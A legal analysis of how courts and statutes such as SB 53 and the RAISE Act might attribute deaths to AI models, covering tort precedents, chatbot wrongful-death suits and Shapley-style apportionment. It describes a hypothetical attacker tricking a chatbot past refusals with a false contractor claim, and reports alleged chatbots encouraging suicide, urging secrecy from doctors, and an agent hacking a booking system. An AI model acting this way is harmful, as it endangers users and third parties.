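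A risk ratio above 2, from a well-run trial on people like the attacker, is therefore good evidence that he needed the model, but a ratio below 2 is much weaker evidence that he did not. Judges who require a ratio above 2 would reject some claims in which the attacker did need the model.

### A number for "material"

SB 53 sets no numerical cut-off for a material contribution, and developers don't share one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their frameworks define risk tiers and thresholds differently. Gupta and colleagues propose one of the few explicit rules. They call uplift material if the model raises at least one of their scores by 10 percent or more of the scale and the increase is statistically significant at the 5 percent level after correcting for testing many scores at once. The model must meet this standard both when people write new plans and when they revise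 old ones.

A fixed rule makes it harder for a developer to decide what counts as alarming after seeing its results. This one requires the success rate to rise by 10 percentage points. Chatbot A meets that threshold when compared with no AI, adding 15 points, but not when added to B, where it adds 5. The doubling rule gives the same results in both cases, but the two rules give different results for the rare weapon in the table, where the model multiplies the chance of success by nine but adds less than one point. Because catastrophes are rare, a cut-off in percentage points could miss the models that matter most.

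The requirement to pass both comparisons is also hard to reconcile with the statute. If a model helps people who start from nothing but not those who already have a plan, it has still helped an attacker who started from nothing.

Small trials also rarely achieve statistical significance. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 100 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting A's increase from 10 to 25 percent. It needs about 1,250 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the increase from 25 to 30 percent when people already have B. A developer that includes rival models in its baseline therefore makes the uplift smaller and an ordinary trial much less likely to detect any.

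A regulator could avoid rewarding weak trials by reversing the burden of proof before release, requiring developers to show that uplift is probably below the cut-off. The trial by Hong and colleagues would not meet that standard if the cut-off were a doubling of success, because its upper limit was 2.62. Using the same rule to impose penalties after an attack would be unfair, because it would treat a lack of data as proof that the model had contributed.

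## When a person acts on what a model says

Even if a trial showed that attackers rarely succeed without chatbot A, A's developer could point out that the man who acted on A's answers chose the hospital and shut down its network himself. His decision might be a superseding cause, a later act or event that relieves an earlier actor of legal responsibility for the harm. Courts normally consider whether there was a superseding cause only after finding a factual cause.

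### When a crime relieves an earlier wrongdoer

Judges once held almost automatically that a deliberate crime relieved an earlier careless party of liability for the resulting harm. In Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad (1910), a railway tank car derailed and spilled gasoline into a street. A man named Duerr struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. Duerr said he had wanted to light a cigar, but there was evidence that he had meant to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if Duerr had been careless but not if he had been malicious.

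That rule works badly when the danger of a crime is the reason for taking care. A hotel that gives a guest's key to a stranger is careless because the stranger might rob the guest, so it would be odd if the robbery excused the hotel. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, another person's act, even a crime, does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent. The Restatement (Third) gets similar results by limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

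A defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting (1980), a contractor had put too little protection around an excavation in a New York street. A driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove into the site, where boiling enamel burned a worker. New York's highest court upheld the contractor's liability even though nobody had predicted the seizure, because a car entering the site was the kind of accident a proper barrier would have guarded against.

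California's standard jury instruction on later crimes requires a careless defendant to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation to commit that type of act. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), the Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against a radio station for what listeners did in response to its words. The station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The court reasoned that reckless driving by young contestants was the hazard the station had created.

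Suicide has separate rules. Courts traditionally treated it as a superseding cause unless the defendant had custody of the person or had caused a mental state that left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeals court adopted the exception for uncontrollable impulses and allowed liability more readily where the defendant had meant to cause serious mental distress.

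### New York's 2025 clause on intervening people

New York legislators passed their own version of these rules in the RAISE Act in June 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer "caused or materially enabled" by using, storing or releasing a frontier model. The harm must come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through criminal conduct by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention.

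A further sentence deals with harm "inflicted by an intervening human actor". Such harm does not count as a result of the developer's activities unless all of these conditions hold:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated that conduct.

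New York courts already used the substantial factor test, so the first condition would have been familiar to them. The law firm Baker McKenzie paraphrased the condition in a briefing as being a substantial factor in "enabling or increasing the likelihood of" the harm. This is looser than the statute's wording, which is only "bringing about", because a model can make attacks more likely in general without playing any part in the one that happened.

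The firm also called the sentence a "legal defense", but legislators put it in the definition of critical harm, so the Attorney General would probably have had to prove all three conditions. A family suing in California has an easier task because the defendant must prove that a crime was unforeseeable.

The word "probable" also makes the clause harder to satisfy than the ordinary tort standard, under which an unlikely crime can be foreseeable. Suppose that one chatbot user in 10 million attempts a mass attack. Any particular user is very unlikely to do so, but a chatbot with 500 million users would have about 50 attackers. The clause refers to a consequence of the developer's activities, which include releasing the model to everybody, so a court should probably consider all the users together. A developer with few users might then escape responsibility for a conversation that would count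 against a developer with many.

The condition about prevention brings fault into the definition. If no reasonable safeguard could have stopped people from misusing a model, the resulting deaths would not count as critical harm. The act also banned deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so the same exclusion would have applied before release. A developer could have argued that the ban did not cover its model because nobody knew how to control what users did with it. The state could have replied that not releasing a model is itself a safety protocol. However, the act describes such protocols as documented protections and procedures, which does not obviously include not releasing a model.

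By its grammar, the text requires that the safeguards be able to prevent the person's conduct, but Baker McKenzie's summary refers to preventing the harm. The two readings give different answers when a better filter would have made an attack fail but would not have stopped the attacker from attempting it.

The clause would have mattered mainly for weapons, because the rest of the definition required a model to act with no meaningful human intervention. If there was an "intervening human actor", that requirement would usually not have been met.

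### What remains after the amendments

The 2026 amendments removed the sentence on intervening people. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill with wording almost identical to SB 53, and legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor agreed to sign the original bill in return for a separate one making the changes. She signed the original in December 2025 and, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), the amending bill on March 27, 2026.

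The New York Assembly's version of the amending bill repeals the whole 2025 article. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk uses SB 53's phrase "materially contribute" and has no exception for intervening people. The bill keeps a provision that lets a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" is responsible for a harm.

This provision keeps the argument available but does not specify when it should succeed. The new definition, like SB 53's, covers a model that gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon, and someone has to use that assistance. If every deliberate crime relieved the developer of responsibility, this part of the definition would cover almost nothing, so a court should not read the old rule from Watson into it. A developer could still argue that a particular use was unforeseeable, because both states' definitions require a foreseeable risk.

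Other bills assign responsibility differently. A Rhode Island bill would make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model. It applies only if the model does something that would be a tort or crime for a human, and neither the user nor an intermediary intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The hospital's attacker intended the shutdown, so A's developer would not be strictly liable under this bill. The federal AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki, would cover products that are unreasonably dangerous when "misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Under that wording, the developer could be held responsible because an attack was foreseeable.

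### Books of instructions

Long before chatbots, people sued publishers over instructions that readers had followed. In March 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son Trevor and his nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Trevor's father had hired Perry to get the money from the boy's legal settlement. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, from Paladin Press and followed many of its instructions.

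The victims' families sued the book's publisher, Paladin, for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin wanted a ruling on whether the First Amendment barred the claim, so it stipulated for that purpose that it had intended criminals to use the book, had known they would, and had assisted Perry. The trial judge ruled for Paladin, but in Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997) the Fourth Circuit reversed and allowed the claim to go to trial. Paladin settled in 1999, before the trial. The families therefore never had to prove that Perry, who already had a client and a plan to kill, committed the murders because of the book.

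In *Rice*, the Fourth Circuit thought a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent from the book's contents and marketing, even without the stipulation. But it suggested that the First Amendment might protect a publisher that merely knew or could foresee that somebody would misuse its information.

Herceg v. Hustler Magazine (1987) shows how a claim can fail without such intent. A 14-year-old boy died after apparently trying a dangerous practice that the magazine had described but warned readers not to try. A friend found a copy open at the article near his body. A jury awarded damages to the boy's mother and the friend, but the Fifth Circuit reversed because the article had not incited anyone. The court also declined to uphold the verdict on a negligence theory, because the case had gone to trial only on incitement.

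In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng sued Putnam, the US distributor of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They had used the book to pick wild mushrooms, eaten them, and needed liver transplants. They said the book had misled them about which species were deadly. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Putnam, which had neither written nor edited the book. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under strict liability law, and that a publisher has no general duty to check them. It did not decide whether an author could be liable.

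### Charts, and help for a terrorist group

Courts have treated some information as a product in cases about aeronautical charts, several of them against Jeppesen, which published charts for pilots. Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen (1981) involved a crash near Las Vegas and a chart that showed two views of the approach at different scales. In Saloomey v. Jeppesen (1983), a chart wrongly showed that an airport had a full instrument landing system. In Brocklesby v. United States (1985), the Ninth Circuit upheld strict liability against Jeppesen even though the error came from a landing procedure that the government had designed.

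The Ninth Circuit distinguished these cases in *Winter* by comparing a chart to a compass, and the mushroom encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A chatbot is like the compass because it is software that people use to solve particular problems, but it is also like the book because its output is mostly language.

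In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether companies that ran general-purpose services were liable for helping a terrorist group. A gunman working for ISIS had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money and their algorithms had recommended its posts.

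The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrongdoing, and the platforms had treated ISIS like any other user. The Court contrasted this with Halberstam v. Welch (1983), in which a woman had kept the accounts for her partner's burglary business for years and was held liable for a murder he committed during a burglary. The Court also left open whether a company could be liable for providing a routine service in an unusual way, or for selling especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group.

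A claim that the defendant aided a crime largely avoids the problem of superseding cause, because a person who knowingly helps with a crime cannot easily escape liability by arguing that someone else committed it. But the claimant has to prove much more about the defendant's state of mind than in a negligence case.

### Answers written for one user

*Winter* is a weaker precedent for a chatbot's developer than it first appears, because a chatbot answers after the user has described his problem. Putnam had finished its book before anyone read it and could not see what Winter and Zheng had picked. Someone who sends a chatbot a photograph of a mushroom gets an answer about that mushroom and can ask again if its gills look wrong. This is more like a consultation, and courts have long expected more care from a professional advising one client than from a publisher addressing the public.

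The chart cases are also of limited use to the hospital victims, because the charts were dangerous due to wrong or misleading content, whereas A's commands worked. A product claim would have to identify A's failure to refuse as the defect.

A chatbot's contribution can be easier to prove because it responds to a user's mistakes. If the attacker pasted an error message into A and then entered the network with the corrected command, the logs would show exactly what A had added. In *Rice*, the families could only compare the manual's instructions with what Perry had done.

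It does much less to prove that the developer knowingly participated. *Taamneh* suggests that automatic tailoring is not enough, because the platforms' algorithms matched ISIS's posts to the users most likely to want them. But those algorithms distributed material that ISIS had written, whereas A wrote the commands. A court could regard that as active help, but it would still need a reason to attribute knowledge of the plan to a company whose employees never saw the conversation.

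Training a model to refuse harmful requests is good evidence that the developer did not share Paladin's admitted intent. But it is also evidence that the developer expected people to make such requests, which weakens any claim that the resulting crimes were unforeseeable. Developers also commonly test their models before release against tricks meant to get around these refusals, so they would struggle to call a successful trick unforeseeable. A developer might still argue that a user who tricked the model was so determined that his conduct should be a superseding cause, but this testing weakens that argument.

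### Lawsuits over chatbot deaths

American courts are beginning to consider these questions in suits over one or two deaths each, far below any casualty threshold. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, in February 2024. He had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage the court had to assume that her allegations were true.

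The companies argued that they had no duty to prevent the suicide. Florida courts usually impose such a duty only on those who have custody or control of the person. The court did not accept Garcia's argument that control of the chatbot created a special relationship with her son, Sewell. It instead found a duty because the defendants had released a product that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control that risk. A duty does not establish causation, so a jury could still have decided that Sewell's act relieved the companies of responsibility.

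The court also treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She complained that the app lacked age checks and that its characters imitated human mannerisms. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This reasoning is close to but-for causation, but the companies could have contested it at trial with evidence that age checks would not have kept Sewell away.

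Google was a defendant because it had provided technology and cloud computing to Character Technologies. The court allowed an aiding-and-abetting claim against Google, distinguishing *Taamneh* because Google had allegedly adapted its services to the startup's needs instead of offering them to the general public. In a statement to Reuters, reproduced by Futurism, Google denied creating or managing the app "or any component part of it". Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* points out that the finding about Google's knowledge relied on concerns raised before the startup existed, and that evidence of later corrections could defeat it.

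Nobody tested that evidence at trial. Character.AI and Google agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and other suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) reported that the court had dismissed the case and given the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

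The court said it was not prepared to call chatbots' output speech at that stage, and it did not decide whether free-speech law protects that output. If later judges treat it as speech, they might require proof of intent, as *Rice* suggested for publishers. Families with evidence only of carelessness could then lose.

OpenAI has made a more direct argument about causation. In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed suicide instructions and encouraged him to use them. OpenAI's answer, quoted in Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI also says that Adam had suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, that people he turned to ignored him, and that he broke its terms of service.

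These points support different defenses. Adam's history could be evidence on factual cause, because it suggests he might have died without ChatGPT. It would not necessarily excuse OpenAI if ChatGPT made an existing illness worse, because tort law generally holds defendants liable even when the victim was unusually vulnerable. "Unforeseeable use" is an argument about superseding cause. The terms of service do little to support that argument, since a company that forbids users to ask for advice about suicide has evidently foreseen that some will. According to Thubron, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

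One user's conversations can also lead to more than one death, and the causal question may differ for each. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court, and hers sued in a California court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports an April 2026 ruling by Judge Richard Seeborg that let the federal suit continue alongside the state one. He reasoned that whether the chatbot's behaviour caused her death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his. The ruling decided neither question, but it suggests that a regulator counting deaths should not assume that a model caused all of them because it caused one.

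In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over advice she allegedly followed without intending to harm herself. They claim that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a license (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT planned how to reduce her medication to zero over about 25 days (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*). The family's lawyer said ChatGPT adjusted the plan when she had seizures (Realtid, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, in Swedish).

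OpenAI might argue that Wan broke the chain of causation by hiding the plan from her doctors and refusing a blood test. But the complaint alleges that ChatGPT told her to keep the plan secret and praised her for refusing the test. If so, the conduct that might have relieved OpenAI of liability resulted from the chatbot's advice. Factual cause could be harder to prove, because some people with epilepsy die suddenly even when they take their medicine. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since discontinued. It had not answered in court when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

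Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old, died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026. His family's case against OpenAI relies partly on a police investigation, which they say identified long philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Even if the police did reach that conclusion, a contributing factor need not be a but-for cause, and OpenAI could challenge their reasoning. The family also says that Mathias asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that OpenAI warned nobody. They can therefore base their argument on the company's failure to act after the danger became apparent, as well as on what the chatbot had told him earlier.

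IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide among the claims in the Habib case and two related suits. Such a claim would require more than a foreseeable risk, and the company's safety training would be evidence against it. The San Francisco cases were still undecided when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) on December 1.

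### The attacker's choice in the hospital case

The 2025 version of the RAISE Act would not have covered the attack on the hospital, because a man directed it without using any of the listed weapons. The 60 deaths also fell short of the Act's threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, unless at least 40 others were seriously injured. The Act's sentence on intervening people is still a useful test if applied to the invented case's threshold of 50.

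Suppose A had been trained to refuse requests to break into networks, but it gave the attacker the commands after he said he was a contractor checking the hospital's security.

| Condition in the RAISE clause | Argument for counting the deaths against A | Reply from A's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial factor | The logs show that he entered the network with A's commands | He also had model B, and attackers with B rarely need A |
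| Foreseeable as a probable consequence | The developer trained A to refuse such requests because it expected them | It did not expect this deception to work |
| Reasonably preventable | The developer could have checked that he worked for the hospital | Checks would burden real contractors, and he could have attacked with B anyway |

The condition about prevention is the hardest to apply. Blocking A would prevent about one in six successful attacks by people like him who also have B. An identity check might satisfy the condition if "mitigated" includes lowering the chance of success, but probably not if the safeguard has to stop the person from attacking at all. On balance, the deaths would count against A if the logs showed that he needed its commands and the developer could have checked his identity cheaply. If the state had only the group's success rates as evidence, it would probably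 fail to prove that A was a substantial factor.

*Rice* would give the victims' families little help on these facts. A's developer has not stipulated that it meant to assist criminals, and A's refusal training suggests that it did not. The developer could also dispute that A assisted in the deaths, whereas Paladin conceded assistance in *Rice*. The families' case would look more like *Rice* if the developer had advertised A as a tool for breaking into other people's networks.

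An aiding claim would also be stronger if employees had read the conversation on Monday, understood the plan, and left his account open until he attacked on Friday. A would have kept supplying commands for a crime that the company knew about, and that knowledge would be more specific than the general knowledge the platforms had in *Taamneh*.

If software had flagged the conversation but nobody had read the alert, the developer would probably lack the actual knowledge that an aiding claim requires. Florida courts, for instance, have held that ignoring "red flags" is not enough, according to the order in Garcia's case. This gives a developer a legal reason not to investigate its alerts, though a family suing for negligence could use an unread alert as evidence of carelessness.

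## Harms with several sufficient causes or several AI systems

A's developer can also argue that the attacker could have used another model. The 60 deaths may then be an overdetermined harm, one that would have happened even if any one of its causes had been absent. Such harms are likely with AI because several companies offer models of similar ability, and nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Hilbert (2026) notes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that open-source models can help when closed ones refuse on safety grounds. He presents this as a benefit, but attackers can switch models too.

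A strict but-for rule could clear every model when several can give the same help. Suppose an attacker needs one command and any of five chatbots can supply it. He gets it from A. Without A he would have asked one of the others, so A is not a but-for cause, and the other four are not causes because he never used them. The deaths then count against no model, although they would not have happened if all five had refused. The rule also clears both A and B if he gets a working command from each, because the attack would have succeeded with only one of them.

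Contribution rules avoid this, as the NESS test does with two fires, because they depend on what a model did in the actual attack. But they count the same deaths more than once. If A and B both contributed materially, all 60 deaths count against each. This does little harm if the only result is two incident reports, especially since the two developers may well hold different logs. It is harder to defend if penalties or damages grow with the number of deaths.

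### Degree of responsibility

One way to grade contributions is by how close each came to being decisive. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. A but-for cause needs no changes, so its degree is 1. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

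Their main example is an election that a candidate wins 11–0. One supporter's vote becomes decisive only if five others switch sides, which would make the result 6–5. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Their degrees add up to 6, so degrees of responsibility are not shares of a whole.

If the attacker used both models A and B, and each gave him enough help, A becomes decisive once B is removed. Because this takes one change, A's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and B's is 1/2 for the same reason. If he used only A, although B was also available, B's degree is 0 and A's depends on how the analyst models the case. A's degree is 1 if the analyst may suppose that the attacker would have asked B and got nothing useful, and 1/2 if B was certain to help him.

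When the facts are uncertain, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. In one of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises the risk of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent, and a neighbour then catches one. There is a one-in-three chance that the neighbour would not have caught the cold without the spraying, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, the same as the attributable fraction. If the cold costs the neighbour $300, the farmer's share is $100.

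The same method gives a range for chatbot A. If AI help never turns a success into a failure, then of the 30 in every 100 attackers who succeed with both models, 10 needed no AI, 5 needed A, and between 10 and 15 could have succeeded with either model alone. Any others needed B but not A. If A's degree is 1 for attackers who needed it, 1/2 for those who could have used either model and 0 for the rest, its average is between 33 and 42 percent. The success rates cannot narrow this range because they do not show how many attackers needed both models together.

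To calculate a degree, an investigator has to know which alternatives the attacker had and whether each would have worked. When two models are each sufficient, a developer that makes its model refuse lowers that model's degree from 1/2 to 0, so the measure gives developers a reason to add safeguards where the but-for test gives none. But a model's degree also falls when the attacker gets sufficient help from more models, so a developer can benefit from its rivals' carelessness.

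The measure also may not reflect the size of a contribution. In a version of the election in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), voters control blocks of votes and may split them. A voter with a single vote can have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 even when the other voter controls 1,000. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights, which somebody would have to choose. If A and B were each sufficient but A's help carried three times the weight, their degrees would be 3/4 and 1/4.

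A threshold clause could set a minimum degree for a "material" contribution, but it could not use the degrees to divide the deaths, because they need not add up to 1. Even the minimum could fail when there are many models. If it were 1/10 and an attacker got sufficient help from each of 20 chatbots, each would have a degree of 1/20 and none would meet the minimum.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every possible order, divides a total into shares that add up to it. *MACIE* (2025), a paper on explaining the joint behaviour of AI agents, gives the formula for contributor *i*:

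φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of contributors, *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* achieves, and the sum covers every group that leaves out *i*. A group with no members must have a value of zero, so in the hospital case *v* is the rise in the success rate above the 10 percent baseline, which is 15 percentage points for A, 15 for B and 20 for both.

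| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 15 points | 5 points |
| B, then A | 5 points | 15 points |
| Average | 10 points | 10 points |

A and B each receive 10 of the 30 percentage points, and the other 10 go to the baseline without AI. A's share is one-third, between the 17 and 60 percent that the attributable fraction gives for different baselines. One-third of the 60 deaths is 20, well below the threshold.

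Developers have better incentives than under the but-for test. If A's developer makes A refuse such requests, attackers still have B, so their success rate falls only from 30 to 25 percent. But A's share falls from 10 points to 0, and B's rises from 10 to 15. A's developer is therefore rewarded by more than the immediate fall in risk, and B's developer now has more reason to act.

*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that the NESS test and the Shapley value both give wrongdoers the best incentives, essentially because the victim receives full compensation. In the hospital case, the victim would not be fully compensated if the baseline's 10 points were assigned to an attacker who could not pay. A threshold clause that leads only to reports or fines would not compensate anyone either.

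The success rates needed to calculate Shapley values are hard to get because they must cover every combination of AI models, including no AI. Two models have four combinations, and ten have 1,024. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) acknowledges that the Shapley value can be intractable to compute and offers a shortcut for its own liability model, but a faster calculation does not provide missing success rates. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave participants models from three companies, so its overall results do not show how much each company's model added.

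Because Shapley shares add up to the total, a legislature could use them to divide deaths, but it would first have to specify who counts as a contributor. Suppose the attacker also used a third chatbot as capable as A and B, and the three together raised his chance of success to 31 percent. Each would receive 7 percentage points, so A's share would shrink even though its answers had not changed. If he consulted enough chatbots, he could keep every model's share below the threshold.

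### How courts divide damages

Courts usually divide damages only after deciding who is liable. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full damages from any one liable defendant, who can then seek contributions from the others. California voters limited that rule in 1986 by passing Proposition 51. Defendants remain jointly liable for economic losses such as lost income, but each owes only a share of non-economic losses, such as the loss of a relative's companionship, that matches its percentage of fault.

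Suppose the hospital victims' families prove $60 million in economic losses and $120 million in non-economic losses. The jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the attacker and 15 percent each to A's developer and the third party that made B. If only A's developer can pay, the families can collect the full $60 million plus 15 percent of the $120 million, for a total of $78 million, leaving $102 million uncollected.

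To assign percentages of fault, the jury needs evidence about each party's conduct, but not success rates for every combination of models. Joint liability gives a wealthy developer a strong reason to take care even if its percentage is likely to be small, but a developer that has no assets and gives its model away has much less to lose. A threshold clause could hardly use these percentages, because a jury may take years to decide them and the developer has to report the incident long before then.

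Another option is to divide responsibility by market share when nobody can identify the product that caused the harm. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), Judith Sindell sued over a tumour that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken while pregnant. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not identify which one made her mother's pills. The Supreme Court of California let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each would owe damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made those pills.

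An investigator might face the same problem if an attacker had erased his chat logs. But DES was made to a common formula, whereas chatbots differ in what they refuse. Suppose chatbot A has 40 percent of users and answers 1 percent of requests for help with an attack, while a smaller rival has 4 percent of users and answers half of such requests. If attackers choose chatbots as other users do, the rival is five times as likely to have helped, but if damages were divided by market share, A's developer would pay ten times as much as the rival's. Developers would have little reason to improve their safeguards unless the court adjusted the shares for risk.

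Market shares are also a poor fit for a threshold clause. Over many incidents they might roughly match the harm each product had done, but SB 53 concerns a single incident. Assigning 40 percent of the deaths to a model because it has 40 percent of the market would not show that it contributed to any of them, since the attacker may never have used it.

In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much one person should pay toward a loss that thousands had contributed to. Doyle Paroline had possessed images of child sexual abuse, including two of a victim who sought nearly $3.4 million in restitution. Much of her loss came from knowing that thousands of people had seen images of her, and nobody could show that it would have been smaller without Paroline. The Court rejected a strict but-for test, under which she might have recovered nothing from any of those people.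 It also refused to make Paroline pay for the whole loss, and told the trial court to set an amount reflecting his "relative role in the causal process".

The Supreme Court insisted on but-for causation in *Burrage* and relaxed it in *Paroline* less than three months later, so judges may relax the test when it would excuse every contributor. *Paroline* would be a useful precedent if thousands of AI agents together overwhelmed a hospital's network and removing any one of them would have made no difference. A judge would need a rough estimate of how many agents took part and what each did.

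*Paroline* gives judges factors to consider but no formula. That may be tolerable for restitution, where an imprecise award is better than none, but a developer could not use those factors to predict whether its model would cross a threshold of 50 deaths. Congress later set a minimum of $3,000 for similar restitution orders, which made the smallest awards predictable without measuring anyone's causal role.

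### The attacker's share

The hospital's attacker meant to cause harm, and A's developer presumably did not. Most legal schemes give that difference great weight, but the Shapley calculation does not account for it. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave intention out of their definitions.

The attacker's share can still be large. If he counts as a contributor, any group without him achieves nothing, since no model attacks the hospital unless he uses it. He achieves 10 percent alone, 25 percent with either model and 30 percent with both. Averaging over the six possible orders gives him 21.7 of the 30 points and A and B about 4.2 each, which lowers A's share from 33 to 14 percent. But the calculation ignores intent, so it would give the same 21.7 points to a hospital technician who ran the commands by mistake.

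*How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2024) uses weighted Shapley values to divide damage according to both causation and misconduct. It calls a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and shows that weighted Shapley values always meet this condition. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) argues that the weighted value matches the Restatement (Third)'s method of dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. A court could give the attacker a heavy weight for his intent, but the mathematics does not determine how heavy it should be.

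California juries already divide fault for a harm by percentage. In Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter (1991), a man was assaulted in a bar's parking lot, and the jury assigned 75 percent of the fault to the attacker, 20 percent to the bar for poor security and 5 percent to the victim. A California appeals court held that Proposition 51 limited the bar's liability for non-economic losses to its 20 percent share. The Supreme Court of California held in B.B. v. County of Los Angeles (2020) that intentional wrongdoers cannot use Proposition 51 to reduce what they owe, but this does not help victims whose attacker has no money.

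The Restatement (Third) has a different rule for defendants who fail to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong. They are jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. This gives a developer more reason to prevent attacks, because its liability does not fall when the attacker is more to blame.

A threshold clause should not subtract deaths from the count because an attacker intended them, for the same reason that a deliberate crime should not automatically relieve the developer of responsibility. If it did, the clause would seldom apply to the weapons attacks that legislators plainly had in mind.

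### Developers, deployers and users

Responsibility is harder to divide when nobody intended the harm. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user set the goal, the developer trained the model that determined the method, and another company may have given the agent access to the web.

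Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposed a way to analyse such cases in PNAS in October 2026. He divides the choices behind an AI system into five layers:

- the objective that developers train the system to pursue
- training and alignment, including the choice of data
- deployment, including the audience and safeguards
- the user's instructions
- monitoring and correction after deployment

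At each layer, a court would consider whether the conduct was attributable to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility that party should bear. The more specifically a party intended a particular output, the more responsibility it bears. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a vast number of sides. The die's maker chose the odds, though not the result of any given throw, and can be responsible for dangers in those odds that it should have known about.

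Under this approach, the hospital's attacker would bear the largest share because his instructions were the most specific. A's developer would bear some if attacks of this kind were foreseeable and a reasonable alternative design could have reduced them. The developer's share would shrink if the attacker had bypassed reasonable safeguards.

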